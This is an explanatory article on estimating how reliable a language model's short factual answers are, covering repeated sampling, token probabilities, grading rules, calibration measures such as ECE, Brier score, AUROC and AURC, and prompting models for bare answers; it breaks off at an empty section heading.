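# Estimating how reliable a language model's short factual answers are from its answers alone

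## What does it mean to estimate a model's reliability from its answers alone?

People often use large language models, which are programs that generate text, to answer factual questions. Some of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer usually reads as fluently as a right one. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate how likely an answer is to be right before anyone checks it. A service could use these estimates to show the answers that are likely enough to be right, and look up or withhold the rest. Some methods need numbers from inside the model, while others need only black-box access, meaning that the tester sees only the model's output text.

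The simplest setting for these methods is closed-book question answering, where the model must rely on what it learned in training, without search or documents. If the answer is short, such as a name, date or number, a grader can mark it right or wrong against an answer key.

Suppose a tester asks a model "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" 20 times, each time in a new conversation. The correct answer is Michio Sugeno. In this hypothetical test, 14 replies name Sugeno, four name the same wrong person, and two decline to answer.

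### How a model produces an answer

A model builds its reply from tokens, which are pieces of text about four characters long on average. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the question and the reply so far. It then picks one, adds it to the reply and repeats.

Providers that release these probabilities usually give their natural logarithms, or "logprobs". A probability of 1 has a logprob of 0, and smaller probabilities have negative logprobs, so a value close to 0 means the model strongly favoured that token. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, gives the example of a model labelling a lukewarm remark about a restaurant. "Neutral" has a logprob of −0.0214, which is a probability of about 98%. "Positive" has −4.8219, or 0.8%, and "Negative" has −5.6293, or 0.4%.

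Temperature controls how the model picks from these options. At a temperature of 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Any other temperature *T* raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1. Temperatures above 1 therefore bring the probabilities closer together, and those below 1 move them further apart. In Dong's example, a temperature of 2 would cut the probability of "Neutral" to about 87%, ignoring other tokens. At 0, the model always picks the most probable token, though according to Google's *Content generation parameters* its answers can still vary slightly between attempts. A related setting, top-p, removes the least probable tokens before the draw. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and top-p is 0.5, the model never picks the third.

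The Rosenblatt question needs an answer several tokens long. The probability of a whole reply is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. The probability of an *answer* is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that express it, such as "Sugeno", "Michio Sugeno" and "It was Professor Sugeno", and there are too many to list. Repeated sampling can estimate that sum. At a temperature of 1, with no top-p cutoff, the share of replies that mean "Sugeno" approaches the model's total probability for that answer as the number of attempts grows. Fourteen out of 20 gives an estimate of roughly 70%, without the tester needing to see the model's token probabilities.

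### Why testers often have only the text

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives reasons for working from text, two of which still apply. First, companies sold models such as GPT-4 as services that returned only text. Second, even with full access, a token probability measures how well a piece of text fits what came before it, and every word of the false sentence "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows" fits well.

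Access has changed several times since then. Google introduced logprobs for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud service, in July 2025. In 2026 developers began getting errors when they requested logprobs from Gemini 3 and 3.1, according to the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt asked whether this was a bug and was told on Google's developer forum that the 3.x models intentionally no longer return logprobs. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, although someone in the earlier thread had reported losing them on 2.5 as well.

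At OpenAI, access to logprobs depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove requests for logprobs, and any temperature setting, unless they switch reasoning off. Reasoning cannot be switched off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) confirms that logprobs are unavailable for Astra, but its entry for the newer GPT-6.2, released in November, does not mention them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, users tested four models from the previous generation: GPT-5.1, 5.2, 5.3-codex and 5.4. They got the probability of the chosen token from all four, though some requests for the probabilities of alternative tokens failed with server errors.

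Token probabilities can be a misleading guide to a reasoning model's reliability. Such a model writes out its working, often hidden from the user, before it answers, and the probability of the answer's tokens depends on that working. If the model has already settled on a name in its working, it may give that name a probability near 100%, even if another attempt would have produced a different name.

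The position in late 2026 for the models with some evidence either way was this:

| Models | Token probabilities | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | Not adjustable |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently yes, with reasoning off | Adjustable with reasoning off |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, by a user's report | Adjustable |
| Gemini 3.x | No, by a forum reply | Deprecated |
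| Gemini 4 | Unclear | Developers must remove the setting |
| Llama, Qwen and other models with downloadable weights | Yes, for testers who run the model themselves | Adjustable |

Gemini 2.5 is an exception, but Google (2026) limited it in September to existing users. Anthropic's Claude interface had no setting for token probabilities as of 2025. The current documentation would show whether later versions have one.

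Losing the temperature setting also changes what repeated sampling measures. Google tells developers that Gemini 3.x models manage their own sampling. A tester can still ask such a model the Rosenblatt question 20 times, but can no longer treat 14 out of 20 as an estimate of the model's probability of giving that answer at a temperature of 1. It instead estimates how often the service, as its provider runs it, gives that answer, which may be more useful to someone deciding whether to rely on the service.

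### Four things people call reliability

A tester who asks the Rosenblatt question once and gets "Michio Sugeno" wants to know the chance that this answer is right. The answer is already either right or wrong, so the chance describes how much the tester can tell before checking. To estimate it, the tester needs to know what share of past answers with similar evidence were right.

The model's success rate on the question is a different quantity, because it covers all the replies the model might give. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, define it as an expected accuracy:

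$$A(q) = \sum_r p(r \mid q)\, c(r)$$

Here *p*(*r* | *q*) is the probability that the model gives reply *r* to question *q*, and *c*(*r*) is 1 if the reply is right and 0 if it is wrong. They approximate the sum with 20 replies sampled at a temperature of 1, because no one can go through every possible reply. In the invented example, this gives 14/20, or 70%. Leaving out the two refusals would give 14/18, or 78%, so a tester has to say which figure they are reporting. However high the success rate is, a user who happened to get the other name still has a wrong answer.

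The success rate is easily confused with answer frequency, the share of attempts that give the same answer. A tester without the answer key can measure only the frequency. Ni and colleagues use a version of it as their measure of confidence. They take the reply the model gives when it always picks the most probable token, and calculate the share of the 20 sampled replies that agree with it in meaning. If that reply is "Sugeno", the answer frequency is 70%, the same as the success rate, but only because "Sugeno" is correct. If the award had gone to the other person, the success rate would be 20% (4/20) and the answer frequency would still be 70%.

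How much this matters in practice depends on how often a model's most frequent answer is wrong. Ni and colleagues compared answer frequency with success rate for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on trivia questions. The two were highly correlated, but the model was generally overconfident, meaning its answers agreed with each other more often than they were right. Frequency therefore helps distinguish more reliable answers from less reliable ones, but reading it directly as a probability of being right is risky.

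Most published test scores report accuracy over a set of questions. A model that gets 400 of 1,000 questions right has an accuracy of 40%, but this figure gives little information about any single question. The model might always get the same 400 questions right and the others wrong, or it might have a 40% chance of getting each question right. Asking each question repeatedly would distinguish these cases, because the model would give a mix of right and wrong answers to the same question only in the second case.

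Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tester finds 200 other questions on which the model gave its favourite answer 14 times out of 20, and that the favourite was right on 110 of them. Answers given 70% of the time were then right on only 55% of the questions. For a tester who knows nothing else about the Rosenblatt question, 55% is the better estimate of the chance that "Sugeno" is right. A model can be perfectly calibrated without being accurate. For example, it might always report 30% confidence and be right 30% of the time, which would make it of little use for answering questions. Accurate models can also be overconfident, as when a model claims to be certain of every answer but is right 90% of the time.

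### What evidence the text contains

Repeating the same question shows how consistently the model gives one answer. Rewording it, for instance as "Which researcher won the 2010 Rosenblatt Award from the IEEE?", shows whether the answer depends on the phrasing. The tester can also ask the model for a stated confidence, which is a probability, written next to the answer, that the answer is right. Other models can answer the same question for comparison, or judge the first model's answer. Refusals are also evidence, since a model that declines to answer in two of 20 attempts may recall the fact less reliably than one that always gives a name.

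All of this evidence comes from the models themselves. If a popular web page credited the 2010 award to the wrong person and several models learned from it, they could all repeat the error with high stated confidence, however the question was worded. Text-based methods are best at catching answers that a model makes up afresh each time, because invented details tend to vary, and are much worse at catching mistakes that the model has learned thoroughly. Measuring how common those mistakes are requires graded questions.

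### Early history

People scored probabilities against outcomes long before language models existed. In 1950, the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that researchers still use. The question of whether a language model can identify which of its answers are correct took its present form in 2022, in two papers that approached it differently.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose answers and then measured the probability the models gave to those answers being true. They also trained models to predict whether they would be able to answer a question. Both methods relied on access to the model's internals. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans trained GPT-3 to write its confidence on arithmetic problems in plain text, but most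 outside testers could not do this further training.

From 2023, researchers developed many more methods that work on a finished model and use only its text. Some asked for a confidence figure in the prompt. Others generated several replies and treated disagreement between them as a sign that the model was making things up. Xiong and colleagues put these ideas into one framework that covers how to word the prompt, how to obtain several answers, and how to combine them into one number. Their techniques for obtaining several answers included repeating the question, rewording it and adding misleading hints. They expected a model with a firm answer to keep giving it. They tested the combinations on five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2. No method was consistently best, and all of them performed poorly on questions that needed professional knowledge.

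In August 2026, Lin, Lan and colleagues described the methods for single questions as mature in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, and said researchers increasingly understood how these methods fail. Much of the newer work they survey deals with agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps, so an early mistake can affect later steps.

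## How is a reliability estimate checked against the truth?

Checking a reliability estimate takes many questions with known answers, because even with a well-calibrated estimator, 30% of the answers rated 70% reliable should be wrong. For each question, the tester records whether the answer was right and a confidence score, such as how often the model gave that answer or its stated confidence.

### Marking the answers

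The Rosenblatt question comes from SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions that Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI published in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024). The answer in the key is "Michio Sugeno". Before checking any confidence figure, a tester needs a grading rule for deciding which replies agree with the key.

The strictest common rule is exact match, which accepts a reply only if it is the same as the answer key after a light clean-up, such as ignoring capital letters. Containment accepts any reply that includes the key's wording. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) uses a looser version that also accepts a reply if the key's wording includes it. Many testers instead use a second language model as the grader, giving it the question, the key, the reply and written instructions. In SimpleQA, the grader labels each reply correct, incorrect or not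 attempted.

The table applies these rules to invented replies. The last two columns use Tran's containment rule and SimpleQA's grading instructions. The date question, also from SimpleQA, asks for the day, month and year an album was certified Gold, and its answer key is "October 23, 2018".

| Reply | Exact match | Containment | Model grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I think it was Michio Sugeno, but I'm not sure" | Wrong | Right | Right |
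| "Either Michio Sugeno or John Hopfield" | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| "2018" | Wrong | Right | Wrong or not attempted |
| "October 2018" | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong or not attempted |
| "Mitio Sugeno" (another romanisation) | Wrong | Wrong | Right |

Containment gives credit to any reply that mentions the right answer, even one that rejects it. Tran's example is "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper" when the answer is Hopper. SimpleQA's grading instructions allow a doubtful tone as long as the reply settles on the right answer and says nothing false. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) likewise instructs its grader to reject a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one.

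Partial dates cause trouble for every rule. Tran's version of containment accepts "2018", because the key includes it, but rejects the more informative "October 2018", because the "23" in the key interrupts the match. A model grader's decision depends on its instructions. SimpleQA defines "not attempted" as a reply that leaves out part of the answer without contradicting it, which seems to fit a bare year. But when OpenAI had another person answer 1,000 of the questions as a check, the grader marked some such incomplete answers as incorrect, and the researchers agreed. The grading prompt in *Return or Revise?* (2026) gives no credit for answers broader or narrower than the key. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) lists "correct vagueness" as one reason to mark an answer right.

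The main weakness of text matching is that it misses alternative names and spellings. One-way containment requires the answer to contain the key, so "Messi" scores zero if the key says "Lionel Messi", as *MINED* (2025) notes. Adding more variants to the key helps, but nobody can list them all. In *Inside-Out* (2025), 669 answers to questions about people's spouses matched the key exactly, and a model grader accepted another 2,887 that did not. Exact match alone would have missed about four in five of the accepted answers. Exact match rarely gives credit wrongly, though, so a tester can save money by using the model grader only on answers that fail it. *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale* (2025) found that this gave similar results to grading everything with the model.

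Model graders usually agree with people on short answers. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the labels. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), the grader and a human agreed on 98% of questions with a single answer. The grader in *The Curious Case* was 92% accurate on short answers. Tran's grader, however, fell short of a standard set in advance, so that study kept containment as its main rule.

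A grader that is rarely wrong can still cause a large share of the apparent errors when nearly all the answers are right. In OpenAI's check with 1,000 questions, the grader rejected 56 of the person's answers, but 15 of those, more than a quarter, were correct.

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, looked for the replies that are hardest to grade consistently. They had a model grade each reply ten times at a high temperature, then read the replies whose grades varied most. These included approximate numbers, soft refusals and claims that the information did not exist. For numeric answers, they added an acceptable range to the answer key. For example, if the answer is 8,282, the key now accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365.

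The answer key can also be wrong. OpenAI estimated an error rate of about 3% for SimpleQA, so even a model that answered every question correctly would be marked wrong on some. Haas and colleagues removed or corrected many faulty questions, but one of their published examples gives 33.7738, the longitude of Lilongwe, as the city's latitude.

### Four measures

Refusals are neither right nor wrong, so a tester must decide how to treat them before calculating anything. The tester can leave them out, count them as wrong, or use a combined score that penalises errors more than refusals. The formulas below assume that every remaining answer *i* has a confidence *p<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1 and an outcome *y<sub>i</sub>*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. There are *N* answers, of which *R* are right and *W* are wrong.

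**ECE** shows whether the confidence figures can be taken at face value. The tester sorts the answers into groups with similar confidence, called bins, and compares each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are right:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number of answers in bin *b*. An ECE of 0.1 means that confidence and accuracy differ by 10 percentage points on average.

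**The Brier score** shows how close the confidence figures are to what happened, answer by answer:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better, and the expected score is lowest when the reported confidence equals the true chance of being right, so exaggerating or understating confidence does not improve it.

**AUROC** shows how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It compares every right answer with every wrong one and counts how often the right answer has the higher confidence, with half a point for a tie:

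$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{RW}\sum_{i\,\text{right}}\;\sum_{j\,\text{wrong}}\left(\mathbf{1}[p_i > p_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[p_i = p_j]\right)$$

The symbol **1**[...] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and random confidence figures give about 0.5.

**AURC** shows how many errors remain if a service keeps only the most confident answers. The tester puts the answers in order of confidence and calculates the error rate among the top one, the top two and so on:

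$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{\text{errors among the top } k}{k}$$

Lower is better. If several answers have the same confidence, the tester can average over all the ways of ordering them.

### A worked example with ten questions

Suppose a model gets six of ten questions right. Estimator A gives every answer a confidence of 0.6. Estimator B gives 0.9 to the six right answers and 0.8 to the four wrong ones.

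| Measure | Estimator A | Estimator B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | 0.24 | 0.262 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| AURC | 0.40 | 0.113 |

A's ECE is zero because its answers all have a confidence of 0.6 and 60% of them are right. B's six answers at 0.9 are all right, a gap of 0.1, and its four at 0.8 are all wrong, a gap of 0.8. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives B an ECE of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.38. A's Brier score is (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²)/10 = 0.24, and B's is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.8²)/10 = 0.262.

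The AUROC compares each of the six right answers with each of the four wrong ones, which makes 24 pairs. A ties on all of them, and B ranks the right answer higher in every one. B's error rate is zero for the top six answers, then rises to 1/7, 2/8, 3/9 and 4/10 as the other four are added. The average over all ten steps is B's AURC, 0.113, which is the best any estimator could get with these ten answers.

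Which estimator is more useful depends on how a service uses it. If the service shows users the confidence figure, A is better because its figures are well calibrated, while B's are badly misleading, with 80% confidence given to answers that are all wrong. If the service can look up only four of the ten answers, it would find all four errors by using B to choose them. With A it would have to pick at random, and would find 1.6 errors on average.

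The Brier score is nearly the same for both because it combines the two qualities. If the tester puts answers with identical confidence into the same bin, it splits exactly into three parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{conf}_b - \text{acc}_b)^2 \;-\; \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}(\text{acc}_b - a)^2 \;+\; a(1-a)$$

where *a* is the model's overall accuracy. The first sum is a penalty for miscalibration, and the second is a credit for separating answers into groups with different accuracy. The last part depends only on the model. A has no penalty and no credit, so its score is 0 − 0 + 0.24. B has a penalty of 0.262 and a credit of 0.24, which gives 0.262 − 0.24 + 0.24.

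The two measures can also rank real estimators differently. Tran asked Qwen2.5-7B trivia questions, then told the model it was wrong and suggested a false answer. Over 195 questions, the model's stated confidence in its second answers had an ECE of 0.375 and an AUROC of 0.729. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, had a better ECE of 0.260 but a worse AUROC of 0.649. If a study reported only one of these measures, the choice of measure would determine which estimator looked better.

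### What can distort the measures

ECE depends on the choice of bins. B's ECE is 0.38 when confidences of 0.8 and 0.9 go in separate bins. With only two bins, divided at 0.5, all ten answers fall into the upper one. Their average confidence is 0.86 and 60% are right, so the ECE drops to 0.26. It drops because B's slight underconfidence on the right answers cancels some of its overconfidence on the wrong ones.

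Bin edges can also make ECE jump. Suppose A now gives 0.601 to the right answers and 0.599 to the wrong ones. Ten bins of equal width have an edge at 0.6, so the right and wrong answers fall into different bins. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.479, although no confidence figure has moved by more than 0.001.

Expected calibration error (ECE) tends to be too high when the sample is small. It counts gaps between estimated and actual accuracy in both directions as errors, so chance variation adds to it even if the estimator is perfect. In a bin of ten answers that each have a 70% chance of being right, the share of right answers will differ from 70% by about 11 percentage points on average. With 100 answers, the average difference falls to about four points. A tester with few questions should therefore use few bins, and comparing ECE between test sets of different sizes is risky.

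AUROC does not have this upward bias, but it becomes unstable when one label is rare. If a model gets 95 of 100 questions right, each wrong answer accounts for a fifth of all the pairs, so a single unusual error can move the result a lot.

An estimator's ECE, Brier score and AURC all depend on the model's overall accuracy. An estimator that always reports 90% has an ECE of 0 on an easy test where the model is right 90% of the time, and 0.5 on a hard one where it is right 40% of the time. Always reporting the model's exact accuracy gives a Brier score of 0.24 for a model that is 60% accurate and 0.0475 for one that is 95% accurate, though neither estimate helps in choosing between answers. Ordering answers at random gives an AURC equal to the model's error rate.

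*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (Abbasli, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several estimators on Llama 3.1 8B with TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. All of them had an AURC between 0.001 and 0.007, which looks excellent, but their AUROCs ranged from 0.794 down to 0.161, and the lowest was far worse than random. A ranking that poor can have such a low AURC only if nearly every answer counted as right. AUROC does not depend directly on the share of right answers, so it is safer for comparing models with different accuracy, although the difficulty of the questions can still affect it.

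**Wrong labels.** Suppose exact match marks one of B's six right answers wrong because of its spelling. Five answers are now marked right and five wrong, and one of those marked wrong has a confidence of 0.9. B's AUROC falls from 1 to 0.9, while A's stays at 0.5. Labelling errors unrelated to confidence pull every AUROC towards 0.5, so the best estimators' scores fall the most.

Ilia and Aziz (2026) found this pattern in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*. They compared seven estimators on the answers of four small models, using human labels and then various automatic ones. With poor grading rules, the estimator that was actually best often ranked fourth to sixth. Even good rules distorted the results somewhat. On Llama 3.1 8B's answers to TriviaQA, an older set of trivia questions, the best estimator had an AUROC of 0.92 with human labels, which fell by 0.11 on average with the better automatic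 labels.

Grading errors are not always random, so they can favour one method over another. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) showed that researchers could improve a chosen method's rank by picking a suitable grading rule. Few studies guard against this. Ilia and Aziz surveyed 67 papers and found that 61 used automatic labels, but only 14 of those 61 compared the labels with human judgement.

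### Round numbers and ties

Models tend to state their confidence in round numbers. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé asked Qwen3-32B to label 872 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model used only eight different confidence values, and it gave exactly 95% for more than half of the sentences.

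This leaves a service with few confidence thresholds to choose from. Rejecting the least confident 23.6% of the labels left the rest 97.9% accurate. The next available threshold rejected 39.7% and left the rest 98.7% accurate. A service that needed at least 98% accuracy therefore had to reject 39.7% of the labels.

AUROC usually gives half a point for a tie, but the formula in *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs* (2026) omits the half point and would give Estimator A a score of 0 instead of 0.5.

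Merdjanovska and colleagues studied a different measure, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve (AUARC). It is similar to AURC but uses accuracy instead of error. The tester rejects more and more of the least confident answers, plots the accuracy of the rest, and takes the area under the curve. When there are few distinct confidence values, the curve has only a few real points, and the tester must choose how to join them. Linear interpolation draws straight lines between the points, while stepwise interpolation keeps accuracy constant until the next real threshold.

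The choice changed which method looked best. The table shows averages over four classification tasks, with each method's rank for that model in brackets.

| Method | Qwen3-32B, linear | Qwen3-32B, stepwise | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, linear | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer frequency over four attempts | 0.808 (1) | 0.683 (5) | 0.814 (1) | 0.703 (4) |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 (2) | 0.713 (4) | 0.801 (2) | 0.771 (3) |
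| Stated confidence, with two guesses | 0.757 (3) | 0.731 (2) | 0.795 (4) | 0.775 (2) |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 (4) | 0.734 (1) | 0.795 (3) | 0.790 (1) |
| Token probability | 0.723 (5) | 0.723 (3) | Not available | Not available |

Linear interpolation inflates estimator A's AUARC. A's curve has only one measured point, an accuracy of 60% with nothing rejected. By convention, accuracy is 100% once everything is rejected, so linear interpolation draws a line from 60% to 100% and gives an AUARC of 0.8. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.6, which is fairer because A does not separate right answers from wrong ones. Answer frequency over four attempts has a similar problem, because it can take only a few values and all four attempts often agree.

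Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend stepwise interpolation as the correct method, but it can understate accuracy between two real thresholds. Suppose a service wants to reject two of the ten answers using Estimator B. It could pick two of the four at 0.8 at random, leaving six right answers out of eight, or 75%. The stepwise curve shows 60% at that point and the linear one 80%. Averaging over random orderings, as in the AURC figures above, gives the accuracy a service could get. The results from Merdjanovska and colleagues come from classification rather than factual questions, but the arithmetic is the same for any score with many ties. Asking each question 20 times instead of four would give more possible frequencies, but all the questions with 20 matching answers would still tie.

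### Smoothed ECE

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace bins with a moving average. At each point *t* on the confidence scale, they average the differences between outcome and confidence, giving more weight to answers whose confidence is close to *t*. They then add up the size of that average along the whole scale:

$$\text{smECE}_\sigma = \int_0^1 \left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} K_\sigma(t, p_i)\,(y_i - p_i)\right| dt$$

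The weight *K<sub>σ</sub>* is a bell curve of width *σ*, folded back at 0 and 1 so that it stays within the scale. A wider curve blends more answers and never raises the resulting error. Exactly one width therefore equals the error it produces. Błasiok and Nakkiran use that width, so the tester doesn't have to choose one.

Smoothing prevents small changes in confidence from causing large jumps in ECE. When A's figures change from 0.6 to 0.601 and 0.599, its smoothed ECE rises from 0 to about 0.02, while its binned ECE rises to 0.479. Błasiok and Nakkiran also proved that smoothed ECE is always between *d*/2 and 2√*d*, where *d* is the average distance the confidence figures would have to move to become perfectly calibrated.

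Some researchers fix the bin width instead. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) uses a width of 0.05 to make its results easier to compare with earlier results that used the same width.

Smoothing is less suitable for stated confidence. Estimator B's smoothed ECE is 0.26, because the automatically chosen smoothing width blends the answers at 0.8 with those at 0.9 and some of the errors cancel. Błasiok and Nakkiran suggest that each value can be its own bin when an estimator uses only a few values, which returns B's ECE to 0.38. Smoothed ECE also doesn't measure how well an estimator separates right answers from wrong ones, so Estimator A still gets a perfect score.

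### Rescaling a raw score

Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor separation. If a tester has labelled questions, they can learn what each raw score means in practice and convert it. One common method, Platt scaling, passes the raw score *s* through an S-shaped curve:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha s + \beta)}}$$

The tester chooses α and β to fit the labelled answers. If α is positive, a higher raw score gives a higher probability, so the answers stay in the same order. AUROC and AURC depend only on that order, so they do not change. ECE and the Brier score depend on the probabilities themselves and can improve a great deal.

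Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a series of steps that never go down, chosen to minimise the squared error. On the ten example questions, it would turn B's 0.9 into 1 and its 0.8 into 0, which would give a perfect ECE and Brier score. Ten questions are far too few to trust this conversion, so the tester would need to check it on new ones. Isotonic regression can give neighbouring scores the same value, and these ties can change AUROC slightly. Neither method can separate A's answers, because they all have the same score.

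Abbasli and colleagues tried Platt scaling on scores based on token probabilities. For Mistral-7B on TriviaQA, it cut ECE from 0.044 to 0.010 and left AUROC at 0.621. For GPT-4 on the same test, AUROC stayed at 0.789, but ECE rose from 0.101 to 0.232. Scaling made calibration worse there even though they had fitted it on separate questions, as good practice requires. In a few other cases, AUROC changed as well. Platt scaling applies an increasing curve, which cannot change AUROC on the same answers, so something else must have differed between those runs.

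The 55% estimate for the Rosenblatt question was also rescaled from an answer frequency of 14 out of 20. A tester who changes the model, the prompt or the kind of question would need new labelled answers, because the same frequency may then correspond to a different accuracy.

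## How do you get a bare answer from models of different families?

An answer-only prompt tells a model to return just the answer, without explanation or visible reasoning. Without one, a chat model might answer the Rosenblatt question with a paragraph about Michio Sugeno's career. A grader can still mark a paragraph, but 20 paragraphs are harder to compare than 20 names. A model may also produce several hundred words of hidden reasoning before a two-word answer. A tester who wants to know what a model recalls without reasoning has to control both the visible reply and the hidden text, and most prompt formats control only one.

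### Prompts for base models and chat models

A base model has learned only to continue text, and its developer has not yet trained it to follow instructions. If it sees a question alone, it may continue with more questions, as if it were writing a quiz. The usual solution is to give it a few worked examples and stop where the answer should go:

`Q: What is the capital of Peru? A: Lima. Q: Who wrote Emma? A: Jane Austen. Q: Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? A:`

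A short name is now the most natural continuation. The model often goes on to write another "Q:", so the tester sets the software to stop there. The examples can also affect what the model answers. If none of them includes the answer "I don't know", the model is less likely to decline.

Instruction-tuned models have had further training on conversations. Developers write each conversation as one long text, with markers that show where each turn starts and ends. This layout is the chat template. For the Rosenblatt question, the text has a marker that opens the user's turn, then the question, a marker that closes the turn, and a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model continues from there. Llama and Qwen use different markers, so a tester who runs them must apply the right template. Companies that host models do this themselves, and the tester sends only the message:

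`Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010? Reply with the name only.`

Worked examples can still be useful with a chat model. The tester writes both the questions and the model's supposed answers, then adds them as earlier turns of the conversation. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) gave models ten such examples before each maths problem.

A system message applies to the whole conversation. The tester can put the instruction there and leave the user's message with only the question:

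`Give only the name, date or number. If you do not know, reply "I don't know".`

For OpenAI's reasoning models, the equivalent of a system message is a developer message, as Microsoft notes in its sample code. The two are not always interchangeable when a request goes through a reseller. APIYI, which resells access to GPT-6 Astra, tested three routes to the model. On one, instructions in a system message had no effect in all three attempts, while the same instructions in a developer message worked all three times. System messages worked every time on the other two.

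### Switching reasoning off

Some models have a setting that turns hidden reasoning off. On GPT-6 models with this setting, the tester sets the reasoning effort to `none`. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't accept that value, and OpenAI tells developers to use `low` instead.

Anthropic calls reasoning "thinking", and its current models differ from one another. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, this setting stops Sonnet 5.5 from thinking before it replies:

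`thinking: {"type": "between_tools"}`

The setting is named after the short progress notes that the model writes between tool calls, such as web searches. A closed-book test has no tools, so the reply contains only text. The setting works at low, medium and high effort but gives an error at the two highest effort levels. The older value, `disabled`, also gives an error on Sonnet 5.5, although Sonnet 5 accepts it.

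Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 have no such switch. The model decides when and how much to think, and the tester can only lower the effort level. Telling the model in the prompt not to think is unreliable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, Fable 5.1 usually follows an instruction to answer directly without deliberating. In Anthropic's tests, the same instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from thinking at medium effort or above.

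The default reasoning setting changes between versions, so a tester who relies on it and sends the same request to an old and a new version may be comparing a model that reasons with one that doesn't. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, GPT-5.1 doesn't reason by default, whereas earlier models in the GPT-5 series default to medium effort and have no `none` setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 doesn't reason by default, but Sonnet 5 does.

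The first Qwen3 models can run with or without reasoning. If the tester sets `enable_thinking=False`, the chat template puts an empty reasoning section at the start of the assistant's turn, and the model continues as though it had finished reasoning. Llama 3 models have no separate reasoning mode, but they may write out their working in the reply.

### Prefill

A prefill supplies the first words of the model's reply. The tester ends the request with an unfinished assistant turn, such as:

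`Answer:`

If the tester starts the model's reply with words that end in a colon (a prefill), the model has to continue from the colon, which makes an introduction like "Great question!" less likely. With Llama or Qwen, the tester adds the prefill after the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Anthropic did not allow a prefill to end with a space. Tokens usually include the space before a word, so a space at the end would give the model a token sequence that was rare in its training.

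Anthropic's newer models no longer accept a prefill. Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 accept one, but Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 return an error. Haiku 5.5 rejects one even with thinking off, according to Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5 migration guide*. Anthropic suggests asking for a direct answer in the system message instead.

For models without prefill, the closest substitute is to put "Answer:" at the end of the user's message. Greenblatt did this for those models and used a real prefill for Claude. A prefill makes "Answer:" the start of the model's response, but when the same text is in the user's message, the response can still begin with anything.

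A prefill can also suppress refusals. Anthropic lists unwanted refusals among the problems that developers used prefills to solve, but in a reliability test a refusal is evidence. After "Answer:", the model can still write "I don't know", but "The award went to" almost forces it to give a name, so a tester may record a guess where the model would otherwise have declined.

### JSON schemas and length limits

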